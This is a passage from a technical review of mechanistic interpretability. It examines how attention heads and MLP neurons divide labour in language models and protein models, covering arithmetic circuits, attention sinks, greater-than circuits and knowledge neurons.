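In phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", one attention head adds to the input of a neuron that promotes "as". The head adds little in "such as" or "so long as". A layer 31 neuron that promotes "number" has two such heads. One is active on rankings, like "peaked at number one", and the other on identification numbers, like "passport number". Looking only at the neuron would not reveal this difference, because it promotes "number" in both cases.

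Most of the explanations were much less accurate than these examples suggest. Each explanation's score is the average of the accuracy of GPT-4's "active" predictions and the accuracy of its "inactive" predictions, so guessing would give about 0.5. The mean score in GPT-2 Large was 0.575. It was higher for next-token neurons than for random neurons in the same layers, so the explanations contain some information. But ten texts are too few to judge an individual explanation. With five active and five inactive texts, random guessing gets at least eight of the ten right about 5% of the time, so some of the best-scoring heads may have scored well by luck.

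GPT-4 also failed to identify the pattern in heads that were active only when the text repeated an earlier phrase that had ended in the neuron's token, which is what induction heads respond to. Its explanations were vague or cited the length of the texts. The repeated phrase was different in every text, so there was no shared wording to find.

To test the explanations causally, Neo and colleagues set single heads to zero and measured the probability of the neuron's token. The probability fell more on texts where the head was active than on texts where it wasn't, and the difference was statistically significant in all three GPT-2 sizes they tested. But the drops were small compared with the original probabilities, and they suggest this is because similar heads were active at the same time or other heads compensated for the missing one.

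The test also doesn't show that a head works through this neuron. Setting the head's output to zero also removes its direct effect on the logits and its effect on every other neuron. A more specific test would remove the head's output only from this neuron's input.

### Neurons that respond to the surrounding text

A neuron can also respond to general properties of a text, such as its subject or dialect, that no single earlier token reveals. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) found such neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small without searching a large corpus for texts that activate them.

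The weight that a first-layer head gives to position $i$ is approximately

$$a_i = \frac{\text{pos}_i\, c(x_i)}{\sum_j \text{pos}_j\, c(x_j)},$$

where $\text{pos}_i$ depends on the position and $c(x_i)$ on the token there. This approximation typically moves only about 5% of a head's attention to the wrong positions. The difficulty is the denominator, because it depends on the whole text. But some heads spread their attention widely and depend only weakly on which tokens they attend to. If such a head gives 500 tokens equal weight, each token makes up 0.2% of the denominator, so changing a few words hardly affects it.

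Gibson chose six heads like this and took their denominators from one ordinary "calibration text". With the denominators fixed, every token in the surrounding text adds a predictable amount to a neuron's input, weighted by the token's position. Gibson could therefore use the model's weights to calculate which tokens raise or lower each neuron's input. He kept the neurons for which at least 20 tokens had a large effect.

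The words that most raise neuron 704's input include "favour", "centre", "London" and "BBC", and those that most lower it include "color", "center", "Texas" and "baseball". Gibson describes it as a neuron for Commonwealth rather than American English. It wasn't active on the calibration text, so the method can find neurons for properties that this text lacks. But the lists mix spelling with subject matter, so an article about London in American spelling would help show which matters more.

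On 1,000 web texts, the estimates had a median correlation of 0.95 with the six heads' actual contribution to each neuron's input. The method works less well on texts with an unusual share of common words such as "the" and "of". On passages from the Bible, the method consistently underestimated the heads' contribution to a neuron that responds to religious texts. A calibration text from the same domain might fix this.

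The correlation covers only the six heads' combined term. The neuron's activation also depends on the other heads and on the current token, which Gibson always set to "the". The study provides evidence about what activates these neurons, but doesn't test whether the model's predictions depend on them. It would also be difficult to extend to newer models, because Llama and many others encode position by rotating queries and keys, so how strongly a head favours one token over another can change with distance.

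### How numbers reach the arithmetic neurons

The best evidence that heads and neurons do different jobs comes from arithmetic. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, patched the output of each attention layer and each MLP block in GPT-J on questions such as "How much is 25 plus 7?". At the last position, attention mattered most in layers 11 to 18 and the MLP blocks around layer 20.

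An important component could be carrying the two numbers or the answer. Repeating the patching with pairs of questions that have the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, helps tell these apart. A component that carries the numbers should still have an effect, while one that carries only the answer should have none. The later half of the MLP blocks at the last position accounted for 40.2% of the total effect of all MLP blocks with ordinary pairs and 4.4% with same-answer pairs. The effect of the attention layers did not change substantially. So attention seems to bring in the numbers, and the later MLP blocks seem to add the answer. Pythia 2.8B and LLaMA 7B gave similar results.

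Stolfo and colleagues also report an experiment on "neurons", but they use the word for coordinates of an MLP block's output, which are not neurons in this report's sense. They didn't separate the attention heads either.

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, took a different approach and removed as much communication between tokens as they could without ruining Llama-3-8B's answers. They made three changes:

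- **Layers 0 to 14:** They replaced the residual stream at each position with its average over prompts that have the same token there but different numbers elsewhere. After layer 14, each position therefore had information about its own number but none about the others.
- **Layers 15 and 16:** Only the last position could attend to the rest of the prompt.
- **Layer 17 onwards:** Every position could attend only to itself and to the first token.

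The reduced model still gave the right answer on 99.5% of the three-number additions that the full model gets right. Two layers of attention are therefore enough to bring all the numbers to the last position, and the model doesn't need to add the first two before it processes the third. The full model could still do more in its early layers, however. Layer 15 is also necessary, since accuracy fell sharply on every task when Mamidanna and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to the other tokens in that layer alone.

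They then removed heads from these two layers one at a time, always choosing the least important. On three-number additions, accuracy was still 93.0% with four of the 64 heads left. Three of those four attend to one number each. Head 21 in layer 16 attends to the first number and head 13 in layer 15 to the second, as Nikankin and colleagues also found. Head 3 in layer 15 attends to the third number. With just these three heads, accuracy was 64.5%.

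The reduced model's accuracy depends heavily on how the prompt states the problem. The table gives its accuracy on problems that the full Llama-3-8B answers correctly.

| Prompt format | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols ("A + B =") | 85.4% | 98.7% |
| Words ("The sum of A and B is") | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction ("If you add A to B, you will get") | 99.5% | 90.5% |
| Word problem about cookies | 0.5% | 2.0% |
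| Python program | 0.1% | 2.0% |

Mamidanna and colleagues attribute the results in the last two rows to missing components for understanding language and code. Losing the instruction probably isn't the whole explanation, because they computed the averages separately for each format, so the averages should still preserve the task, such as addition. The numbers may instead have to move in two steps. In a program that sets `a` to 42 and later prints `a + b`, one head could copy 42 to the second `a`, and another could then copy it to the last position. The reduced model cannot make the first copy.

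It is also less accurate on multiplication in symbols (71.0%) than on either operation in the table's first row. In Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, the best versions needed seven or eight layers of attention to the numbers instead of two, and still kept only 62% and 65% of the correct additions.

### Neurons that turn heads off

Mamidanna and colleagues had to let other tokens attend to the first token in their prompts, because performance collapsed when they blocked this connection. The connection seems useless, since the first token is the same marker every time. Attention heads in most language models put a large share of their attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues propose that a head turns off by attending to the first token, and that some neurons control whether it does so.

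A head's attention weights always add up to one, so it can't attend to nothing, but it can attend to a token from which it copies very little. For the median head in GPT-2 Medium, the vector copied from the first token is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. If a head splits its attention equally between the first token and the rest of the text, raising the first token's attention score by 2 increases its weight to 88% and leaves 12% for the other tokens. The head then copies about a quarter as much from the other tokens, in the same proportions as before.

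A neuron can raise that score because a head computes it from the residual stream at the position that is attending. The head multiplies the stream by a query matrix $W_Q$ and takes the dot product with the first token's key vector, $k_1$. Gurnee and colleagues therefore score each pair of neuron and later head by

$$h = w^{\text{out}}_u W_Q \cdot k_1,$$

after scaling the output vector to length 1. A positive score means that activating the neuron should raise attention to the first token and weaken the head's output. A negative score means the opposite.

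This score can be misleading, because a neuron that raised the attention scores of all tokens equally would leave the attention weights unchanged. The researchers therefore tested neurons directly. They took neuron 3594 in layer 4, which has the highest score in its layer for head 0 in layer 5, and deleted its contribution from that head's input only. Where the neuron had been active, the deletion made the head attend less to the first token and made its output vector longer. They show five more examples.

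The deletion affects only one path, so the result is good evidence that the neuron reduces the head's activity. The experiment doesn't establish the neuron's full functional role, because it doesn't show what kind of text activates the neuron or whether the model's predictions change.

Other studies support the idea that attending to the first token turns a head off. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating heads that attend heavily to the first token consistently has little effect. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) analyses a task in which a model has to act when a trigger appears and do nothing otherwise. It proves that a single softmax attention layer can get arbitrarily close to solving this task only by putting nearly all its attention on the first token whenever there is no trigger. ReLU attention, whose weights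 don't have to add up to one, can solve the task without doing this.

A head that is usually off may still be important when its trigger appears, and averages over ordinary text would hide this. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) covers models that have other ways to turn heads off, through a learned sink parameter or an explicit gate for each head. In these models, a search based only on the first token's key could miss neurons that control heads. It might not miss all of them, since the first token in DeepSeek-V4 still receives substantial attention despite the added sink parameter.

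### How MLP blocks create attention sinks

The neurons that Gurnee and colleagues describe act at the position that is attending. MLP blocks can also affect attention by changing the representation of the token that receives it. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, studied this in GPT-2 Small. The model has a learned vector for each position, and the first MLP block turns the vector for position 1 into one with very large values in a few coordinates. Later heads give high scores to keys with large values in those coordinates.

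They measured how much attention later tokens give to position 1, averaged over heads in layers 4 to 11, after various changes to the model:

| Change | Attention to position 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 1.7% |
| After the first MLP block, swap the processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 3.5% |
| At the same point, swap the original position vectors instead | 55.7% |
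| Skip all MLP blocks | 28.3% |

The third and fourth rows are the strongest evidence. Swapping the MLP block's version of the position signal almost removes the sink at position 1, but swapping the original vectors at the same point has no effect, so the MLP block's version attracts the attention. The last row is harder to interpret because skipping every MLP block disrupts much else in the model, and half of the sink still remains.

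Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that other architectures have sinks without some of these parts. In LLaMA-2, which has no learned position vectors, *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) traces the process to individual neurons. The first attention layer makes the first token distinguishable from the rest, and one neuron in the first MLP block (gate neuron 912) perfectly separates it from them. A small set of neurons then gives the first token's residual stream an unusually large norm, and a larger norm correlates with more attention from later heads. This looks like a chain from head to neuron to head, although the last link is a correlation.

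The same neurons also respond to long runs of one repeated word, likely because the first token can attend only to itself. In the first layer, a head that attends to many identical tokens outputs $\sum_j a_{ij}\,x W_{OV} = x W_{OV}$, the same as if it had attended to one. This makes the repeated word hard for later components to distinguish from a first token.

Sinks can also appear later in a text. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) finds that certain MLP blocks in the middle layers turn ordinary tokens into sinks by giving them a vector that points in the same direction as the first token's. Tokens given a longer vector attract more attention and remain sinks for more layers.

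### Do heads move information and neurons compute on it?

Researchers often say that heads move information and neurons compute on it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, describes heads as "routers" between positions and MLP layers as processing information within a position. Part of this follows from the architecture, because an MLP neuron receives input only from its own position. Even the GPT-2 Medium neurons that respond to a comma in the previous token depend on an earlier head to carry that information to their position.

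The summary describes arithmetic in Llama-3-8B well. It also fits the "number" neuron, where different heads supply the context and the neuron promotes the word.

The summary fits GPT-J less well. Kantamneni and Tegmark sorted the 20 heads that matter most for addition by what they write. Eleven write the helices for the two numbers being added, as the summary predicts, but four heads in layers 15 to 18 also write the helix for the sum. These four take input from earlier MLP blocks, which start building the sum in layer 14, so they may only be passing on a result that neurons have computed. Mamidanna and colleagues found two late heads in Llama-3-8B whose outputs already favour the right answer under the logit lens, even though both attend mostly to the first token. The answer can't come from a token that is the same in every prompt, so these heads are probably reading it from the last position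 and writing it back there, without moving information between positions.

Attention heads can compute while moving information. Gibson's heads average over hundreds of tokens, and the neurons respond to that average. Similarly, if two heads each wrote the size of one number along the same direction in the residual stream, the stream would contain the size of the sum before any neuron acted. This wouldn't work for last digits, which need something like the multiplication inside a gated neuron.

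The summary also leaves out how neurons control attention heads. A head computes where to attend by comparing queries with keys, and MLP neurons can change the result. A neuron that turns off a head contributes to a task by stopping it from moving information.

Single heads may not be the right units for this division of labour. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) finds that a language model attends to the previous token through an interaction between one query component and one key component that several heads share, although researchers usually attribute this behaviour to one head. Removing the interaction destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them moderately or strongly. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) breaks attention layers into learned units and finds that about 25% of these units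 are spread over several heads.

Spreading of this kind would distort the per-head split of a neuron's input. Three heads that share one job might each add only 0.6 to the input, although together they add as much as head A did in the first example. Neo and colleagues' threshold of two standard deviations could miss all three, and removing any one would have little effect.

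## What changes when a head-level circuit is broken down into neurons

In a head-level circuit, each MLP block is a single node. Researchers can report that block 10 matters for a task, but not which of its neurons matter or what they write. Opposing effects within a block can also cancel out. If some neurons together add 3.0 to a logit difference and others subtract 2.8, the block's net effect is only 0.2, so it looks unimportant even though it contains two groups of neurons with strong effects.

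### Named heads and whole blocks

The best-known head-level circuit is for the Mary-and-John task, in which the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found 26 heads in GPT-2 Small and sorted them into seven classes by role. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and mark the name as repeated. S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") carry this information to the last position, where it steers later heads away from "John". Name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

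The circuit keeps 87% of the model's average logit difference of 3.56, but this test removed only heads and left all 12 MLP blocks, with their 36,864 neurons, intact. In a separate experiment, knocking out the first block reversed the sign of the logit difference, while knocking out any one of the others had little effect. Knocking out all 11 others together took the logit difference to −1.1, so the model preferred "John". The single-block knockouts therefore missed the combined effect of the later blocks.

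Connections between heads can also include the work of neurons. Wang and colleagues traced these connections with path patching, which changes what one component sends to another along chosen routes and leaves other routes unchanged. Their routes between heads could pass through any MLP block between them, so a connection from an S-inhibition head in layer 7 to a name mover in layer 9 may include work done by neurons in blocks 7 and 8.

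In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) included MLP blocks as nodes when they studied how Chinchilla 70B picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. They found that 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks account for 80% of the positive direct effects on that letter's logit. Most of the blocks strongly promote one or two of the four letters when those are correct, and have little or even a negative effect on the other letters.

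Lieberum and colleagues warn that treating a block as one node hides which neurons are active and what each one does. They recommend using neurons, or groups of neurons, instead. By Kramár and colleagues' count for the same model, the 13 blocks contain about 430,000 neurons. A block that favours "B" might have neurons that promote "B", neurons that suppress the other letters, or both, and we can't tell which from its total effect.

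### How neurons add up to "greater than"

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, looked inside one of the blocks in their circuit. They gave GPT-2 Small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. They measured the total probability of valid end years minus that of invalid ones, which averaged 81.7% for the intact model.

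The researchers found the circuit by path-patching each component using the same sentence with a start year ending in 01. A component that normally favours years after 32 then favours years after 01, most but not all of which are still valid. The circuit has seven heads and the model's last four MLP blocks, 8 to 11. The score was 72.7%, or 89% of the original, when everything outside the circuit ran on the 01 sentence, and −36.6% when only the circuit did.

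The heads attend from the last position to the start year and copy it. When the start year ends in 32, the logit lens shows their output promoting "32" above every other token, although 32 is not a valid answer. The MLP blocks turn this into a preference for later years. Blocks 9 and 10 promote the years after the start year, and block 11 promotes roughly the first 50 of them. Block 8 works mainly through blocks 9, 10 and 11. Patching its direct route to the logits lowered performance by 14%, and patching its routes through later blocks lowered it by 39%. Block 10 works mainly through its direct route, where patching lowered performance by 56%, compared with 16% for its routes through later blocks.

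It is less clear what information the neurons get from the heads. Hanna and colleagues found that the heads' outputs are arranged in order of start year, which looks useful for comparing numbers. But when they erased the year information that a linear method could extract from these outputs, the score fell only to 64.7%, so the neurons may also receive the year in another form or by another route.

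Hanna and colleagues then path-patched the direct contribution of each of the 3,072 neurons in block 10. Most had almost no effect. None of the important ones computes "greater than" alone, and a single neuron couldn't do so. If the start year is $s$ and $t_y$ is the unembedding vector of year $y$, neuron $u$ adds

$$n_u(s)\,\big(w^{\text{out}}_u \cdot t_y\big)$$

to the logit of $y$, before the final normalisation. The start year can change only the first factor. It makes the neuron's contribution larger, smaller or negative, but the pattern over end years stays the same, whereas the correct pattern has a different cut-off for each start year.

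Several neurons together can produce a cut-off that moves with the start year. In a hypothetical example, nine neurons correspond to the years 10, 20 and so on up to 90. Each neuron is active when the start year is its own year or later, and it then lowers the logits of all years up to and including its own by 1. With a start year of 32, the neurons for 10, 20 and 30 are active. The logit for year 05 falls by 3, for year 15 by 2 and for year 25 by 1, while the logits for years above 30 stay the same. This cut-off is slightly wrong, because the logits for 31 and 32 should also fall, but neurons for the years in between would fix that.

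As with the imaginary neurons, combining more of the real ones gives a better result. The summed contributions of the ten most important neurons form a rough version of "greater than", and those of the top 100 or 200 form a much sharper one. Individually, the real neurons behave less regularly than the imaginary ones. The fourth most important neuron promotes later years whatever the start year is. The tenth lowers the logits of all years by similar amounts when the start year is in about the last ten years of the century. This barely changes the ratio of the probability on valid years to that on invalid years, so the neuron must affect the score mainly by moving probability between years and other tokens.

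"Greater than" may also be the wrong name for what these neurons do. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model should predict an earlier year, but it still predicts later ones, using the same circuit. A label such as "promotes years after the one just mentioned" fits the behaviour on both kinds of sentence.

### Few heads, most blocks and about 3% of the neurons

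Hanna and colleagues broke down one block of their circuit, whereas Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, broke down every block of theirs. They studied protein language models, which are trained to fill in hidden amino acids in a protein's sequence. Each test protein contains a segment that occurs twice, and in the main task the two copies differ by some mutations. The model has to fill in an amino acid in one copy and can use the other copy as a guide. For the paired input, the researchers replaced every amino acid in the other copy with its most likely evolutionary substitute.

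In the larger model, ESM-3, a circuit with 85% faithfulness needed an average of 158 of the 1,152 heads but 46 of the 48 MLP blocks. Since this includes nearly every block, listing the blocks barely narrows down where the computation happens. The researchers ranked the neurons in each of these blocks with integrated gradients and ablated all but the top few percent. The circuit's heads and 2.8% of the neurons per block were enough for 80% faithfulness. The smaller ESM-C needed 7.6%.

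They repeated the search five times on different samples of proteins. The table compares the components in at least four of the five circuits with those in at least one.

| Component | ESM-3 | ESM-C |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 149 of 180 | 102 of 124 |
| MLP blocks | 45 of 47 | 32 of 35 |
| Neurons | 3,394 of 9,461 | 3,510 of 19,233 |

The selected neurons are much less stable than the selected heads. Pomerants and colleagues suggest that some neurons matter only for certain proteins, and that keeping a fixed percentage in every block adds noise. If only 1% of a block's neurons are needed, for example, the rest of the fixed percentage would consist of neurons that hardly matter, and these could easily change from one sample to the next. Either way, a list of neurons from one run is not a reliable guide to which neurons the model uses, even if it gives high faithfulness.

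The neurons also show how a block's net effect can mislead. Pomerants and colleagues identified the property that best predicts each stable neuron's activation, such as a particular amino acid, a group of chemically similar ones, or a position inside a repeated segment. From the middle layers onwards, neurons for repeated segments often count against the right answer, while neurons for single amino acids count towards it. These effects are estimated from gradients, but they suggest that the blocks contain opposing groups of neurons, like those in the example at the start of this section.

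### The same task in text and in images

Researchers can also use circuits made of heads and single neurons to test whether a model uses the same components for two versions of a task. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) did this for Qwen2-VL 7B, Pixtral 12B and Gemma 3 12B, which all accept both text and images. In one of their five tasks, the model is given either a picture of some objects or a list of them in words, and has to answer "How many bananas are there?".

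For each version, the researchers used integrated gradients to find the smallest circuit with over 80% faithfulness. On average, the two versions shared only 18% of their components. They then divided each circuit into the components that act on the image or list (the data), on the question, and at the last position, where the model produces its answer. They corrected the overlap so that 0% means the overlap expected by chance and 100% means identical sets.

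| Part of the prompt | Corrected overlap | Faithfulness after swapping this part of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Image or list | close to 0% | falls to the level of random components |
| Question | 12% | stays high |
| Last position | 38% | stays high |

Nikankin and colleagues swapped parts of the two circuits. For example, while the model worked on text, they kept the question components found with images and ablated those found with text. Faithfulness stayed high, so they conclude that the question parts of the two circuits do the same job with different components, as do the answer parts. Only the components that process the data seem to do different jobs in the two circuits.

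The conclusion about the data fits both columns. The other conclusion is less certain, because a swap leaves in place the components that the two circuits share, and these may account for most of the result. Keeping only the unshared components would be a stricter test. The overlap figures also depend on circuit size. Text circuits contain 7% of the model's components on average and image circuits 15%, so even if the text circuit lay entirely inside the image circuit, the uncorrected overlap would be only 47%. Because neurons vastly outnumber heads, the researchers calculated the overlap for each kind separately and averaged the two. The average doesn't show whether the versions differ more in their heads or in their neurons.

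### What one level implies about the other

Two tasks can share every MLP node but very few neurons. Suppose each task needs 3% of the neurons in every block, and the two selections are unrelated. The head-level circuits then have identical MLP nodes, but only 1.5% of the neurons in the combined set are common to both tasks. Arithmetic in Llama-3-8B is a milder case, as the circuit includes every MLP block but the operators share only some of their important neurons.

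This limits what researchers can conclude when one head-level circuit works on several tasks. Hanna and colleagues tested their circuit on sentences about when something "started" and "ended", where it recovered 98.8% of the model's performance, and on price ranges such as "$1732 to $17", where it recovered 88.9%. The tasks therefore share heads and blocks, but they may or may not share the neurons inside block 10.

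Low overlap between neuron sets is also hard to interpret by itself. Of the ESM-3 neurons selected in at least one of five runs on the same task, only 36% were selected in four or more. Researchers who measure the overlap between two tasks should therefore compare it with the overlap between two runs of the same task. Otherwise they may mistake noise in the selection for a difference between the tasks.

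A faithful head-level circuit may also stop being faithful when researchers prune neurons from its blocks. Suppose a block adds 1.0 to the logit difference, half of it from 20 neurons that add 0.025 each and half from 1,000 neurons that add 0.0005 each. Keeping only the top 20 preserves half of the block's effect. The loss can grow from block to block because later neurons receive altered inputs. Pruning worked well in ESM-3, but the 87% for the Mary-and-John circuit doesn't show how many neurons that task needs, since the figure includes all of them.

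A neuron's activation also depends on which heads are intact, because heads supply much of its input. Pomerants and colleagues scored their neurons in the full model but tested them in a circuit where they had ablated about 86% of the heads. A neuron's activation could be quite different in the circuit, so a label that fits the neuron in the full model might not fit it there. The circuit's high faithfulness makes it unlikely that this happened to most of the important neurons.

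When Wang and colleagues knocked out the three name mover heads, other heads took over and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Head 7 in layer 10, which normally lowers the logit difference, began to raise it slightly. Researchers could look for similar reversals in neurons by repeating the patching inside the finished circuit and checking whether each neuron's effect keeps its sign.

### Whether a head has only one role

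Circuits that split MLP blocks into neurons usually leave attention heads whole. This is reasonable if each head has one role, but some heads seem to have several. The S-inhibition heads, for instance, send the name movers two signals: which name is repeated, and where its first occurrence is. Wang and colleagues separated the two by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which one or both signals pointed to the wrong name. The resulting logit difference was approximately

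$$2.31\,P + 0.99\,T,$$

where $P$ is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and $T$ is the same for the name signal. With only the position reversed, the formula gives −1.32, so the model would choose "John". With only the name reversed, it gives 1.32 and the model would still choose "Mary". The formula describes the four heads as a group, however, so it doesn't prove that every one of them sends both signals.

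Two other heads, head 5 in layer 5 and head 9 in layer 6, belong to both GPT-2 Small circuits in this section. They behave as induction heads on random repeated text. In the Mary-and-John circuit, their output marks the position of the first "John". In the greater-than circuit, they help move the start year to the last position. They probably do this by ordinary induction, because "17" occurs twice in the prompt and "32" follows it the first time.

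In both jobs, the heads attend to the token after an earlier copy of the current one, but later components use different information from the heads' output. Researchers could therefore count the jobs as one role if they define a role by where a head attends, but as two if they define it by what the head writes or which behaviour depends on it.

Head 10 in layer 0 is harder to summarise. On ordinary web text, it mostly attends to the current token, but when that token is a repeated name, it attends to the earlier occurrence.

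Results from Chinchilla suggest a way to divide attention heads into smaller parts. Lieberum and colleagues studied "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last position to the letter of the right answer. They reduced the part of each head's queries and keys that distinguishes the letters to three dimensions, and the head still attended to the right letter just as well. Each head's queries and keys have about 128 dimensions, so the role seems to need only a small part of the head's capacity.

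Even those three dimensions apparently combine two codes, a fairly general one for an item's place in a list and one specific to the letters A to D. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the dimensions encode list position, and tested this by replacing A, B, C and D with random capital letters. Patching attention based on the three dimensions then recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4 as labels, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, though the model also did badly on those questions. A circuit with one node per head would merge the two codes, along with anything else the head does in its remaining dimensions.

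## Facts, backup and other cases where a single-neuron role fails

Researchers can still name the roles of an attention head that has several, but it is less clear that the neurons involved in factual recall have individual roles at all. A neuron for subtraction results between 150 and 180 helps with thousands of problems, but the model can't use a general rule to work out that the capital of Ireland is Dublin. It has to memorise that fact separately, and it may spread the fact over many neurons or store it more than once.

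### Knowledge neurons in BERT

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, proposed that a few neurons express each fact. They gave BERT prompts with a missing word, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". To estimate how much each neuron raises the probability of "Dublin", they used integrated gradients, increasing the neuron's activation from zero to its actual value in 20 steps. They selected neurons that scored above 20% of the highest score on a prompt, then kept only those selected on most of the differently worded prompts for the same fact, to remove neurons that respond to the wording.

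This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, but the procedure largely fixes that number. For each relation, such as "capital of", the researchers first required a neuron to pass on 70% of the prompts, then adjusted this threshold until the average was between two and five neurons per fact. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two with different relations shared only 0.09.

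Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Doing the same to control neurons, which Dai and colleagues selected by high activation alone, changed the probability by less than 2%. The knowledge neurons clearly matter more, but a 29% drop lowers a probability of 0.80 only to 0.57, which still leaves "Dublin" as the top answer.

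They also tried to change facts by subtracting the old answer's embedding from the neurons' output vectors and adding eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became the top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. This is weak evidence that the neurons had stored the old fact, because writing a new answer into the output vector of any neuron that is active on the prompt can produce that answer, and most of the random neurons probably weren't active.

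### Grammar neurons and inconsistent edits

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar. In sentences like "Carl cures those horses", BERT had to fill in "this", "that", "these" or "those". For every noun they tried with "these" or "those", the search found neuron 1094 in layer 9. It found another neuron in 93% of the cases with "this" and 75% of the cases with "that".

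Zeroing the plural neuron also made BERT less likely to predict plural words that the search hadn't used, such as "both" and "several". But it had the same effect on "scattered", which is grammatical with a singular noun ("scattered rioting"), though more common with plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons track which words tend to occur together, which they don't consider knowledge of grammar or facts.

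"Promotes words that go with plural nouns" holds up quite well as a role for a single neuron, since it predicts effects on new words. The result mainly undermines the name "knowledge neuron", because the search finds neurons for whatever the prompts test. The effects are also small. Zeroing the neurons reversed BERT's choice between the right and wrong form in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests by Yao and colleagues in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in only 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

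They also tested ROME, a method that edits the output matrix of a whole MLP block. After they changed Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada when the sentence began with "Ottawa". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain.

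These failures count against the idea that an MLP block stores a fact in one place, where a single edit changes everything that follows from it. They are weaker evidence against single-neuron roles. If the model stores "Canada → Ottawa" and "Ottawa → Canada" separately, a neuron could still have a well-defined role in recalling just one of them.

### How a model looks up an athlete's sport

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to explain how neurons look up a fact, as well as which neurons matter. They studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football, and reduced the lookup to five MLP blocks in layers 2 to 6. These blocks receive the sum of a vector for the first name and one for the surname, and their output gives the right sport 86% of the time.

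A neuron that reads this sum directly can't be a clean detector for basketball players. Suppose each name adds some amount to the neuron's input, and the neuron activates when the total passes a threshold. If it activates on both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, the four names together add more than twice the threshold, so it must also activate on at least one of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan.

The experiments ruled out the simplest alternative, in which each neuron detects a few full names and writes everything the model has memorised about those people. Cutting the connections between the five blocks lowered performance, so later blocks must use intermediate results from earlier ones. The researchers also ablated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. Ablating a neuron that detects his name should affect all nine, but a neuron's effect on one fact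 was almost uncorrelated with its effect on another.

For a third test, they measured how much more a neuron responds to the full name than its responses to the separate names would predict:

$$n(\text{Michael Jordan}) - n(\text{Michael Smith}) - n(\text{Keith Jordan}) + n(\text{Keith Smith}).$$

This is zero if each name contributes separately and positive if the neuron requires both names to be present. In neurons that act directly on the heads that later extract the sport, the neuron's own activation function produced a median of only 23% of this excess. The rest was already in the neuron's input, so earlier neurons had done most of the combining.

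The team's other hypothesis was that early blocks scramble each full name into a vector unlike any other, which later neurons match to a sport. The blocks' outputs did lose over half of the names' additive structure. But a classifier's accuracy at predicting the sport from the residual stream rose steadily from layer to layer, so scrambling and lookup don't happen in separate stages.

Neuron 6045 in layer 5 did have a partial role. It is usually more active on baseball players, and its output promotes "baseball" through a later attention head. Replacing its activation with the mean raised the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, so the typical probability of the right answer fell from 85% to 75%. The neuron partly amplifies a baseball signal that is already present. It also responds to cricket, to "External" in "External Links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping", so "baseball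 neuron" describes it well only within this task.

The team stopped there and considers the attempt to reverse-engineer the lookup mostly a failure. They attribute this to memorised facts having little structure to discover. Knowing one athlete's sport barely helps predict another's, so nothing in training favours intermediate steps that people can name. They suggest treating the early blocks as a lookup table and studying how later components use its output.

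### Routing neurons in GPT-2 Small's last MLP block

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) argues that knowledge neurons in the last MLP block of GPT-2 Small don't store facts. The study is a single-author preprint and covers only this model, on Wikipedia text. Balogh gives names to 27 of the block's 3,072 neurons. Seven "consensus" neurons are each active on more than 75% of tokens. The other 20 form an "exception handler", which Balogh says runs when neuron 2123 is strongly active, on 11.3% of tokens.

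The number of active consensus neurons predicts how the block changes the probability of the correct next token. The block raises this probability by 0.187 on average when none is active and lowers it by 0.020 when all seven are. Balogh calls this a routing program that determines whether to intervene in a prediction.

But Balogh also states that the program is diagnostic rather than causal. Zeroing neuron 2123 changes the model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) by less than 0.1%, and zeroing all 20 exception neurons raises it by 2.1%. Neuron 2123 indicates which state the block is in without controlling it. It has the first part of a functional role, a description of when it is active, but not the third, because the model's behaviour hardly depends on it.

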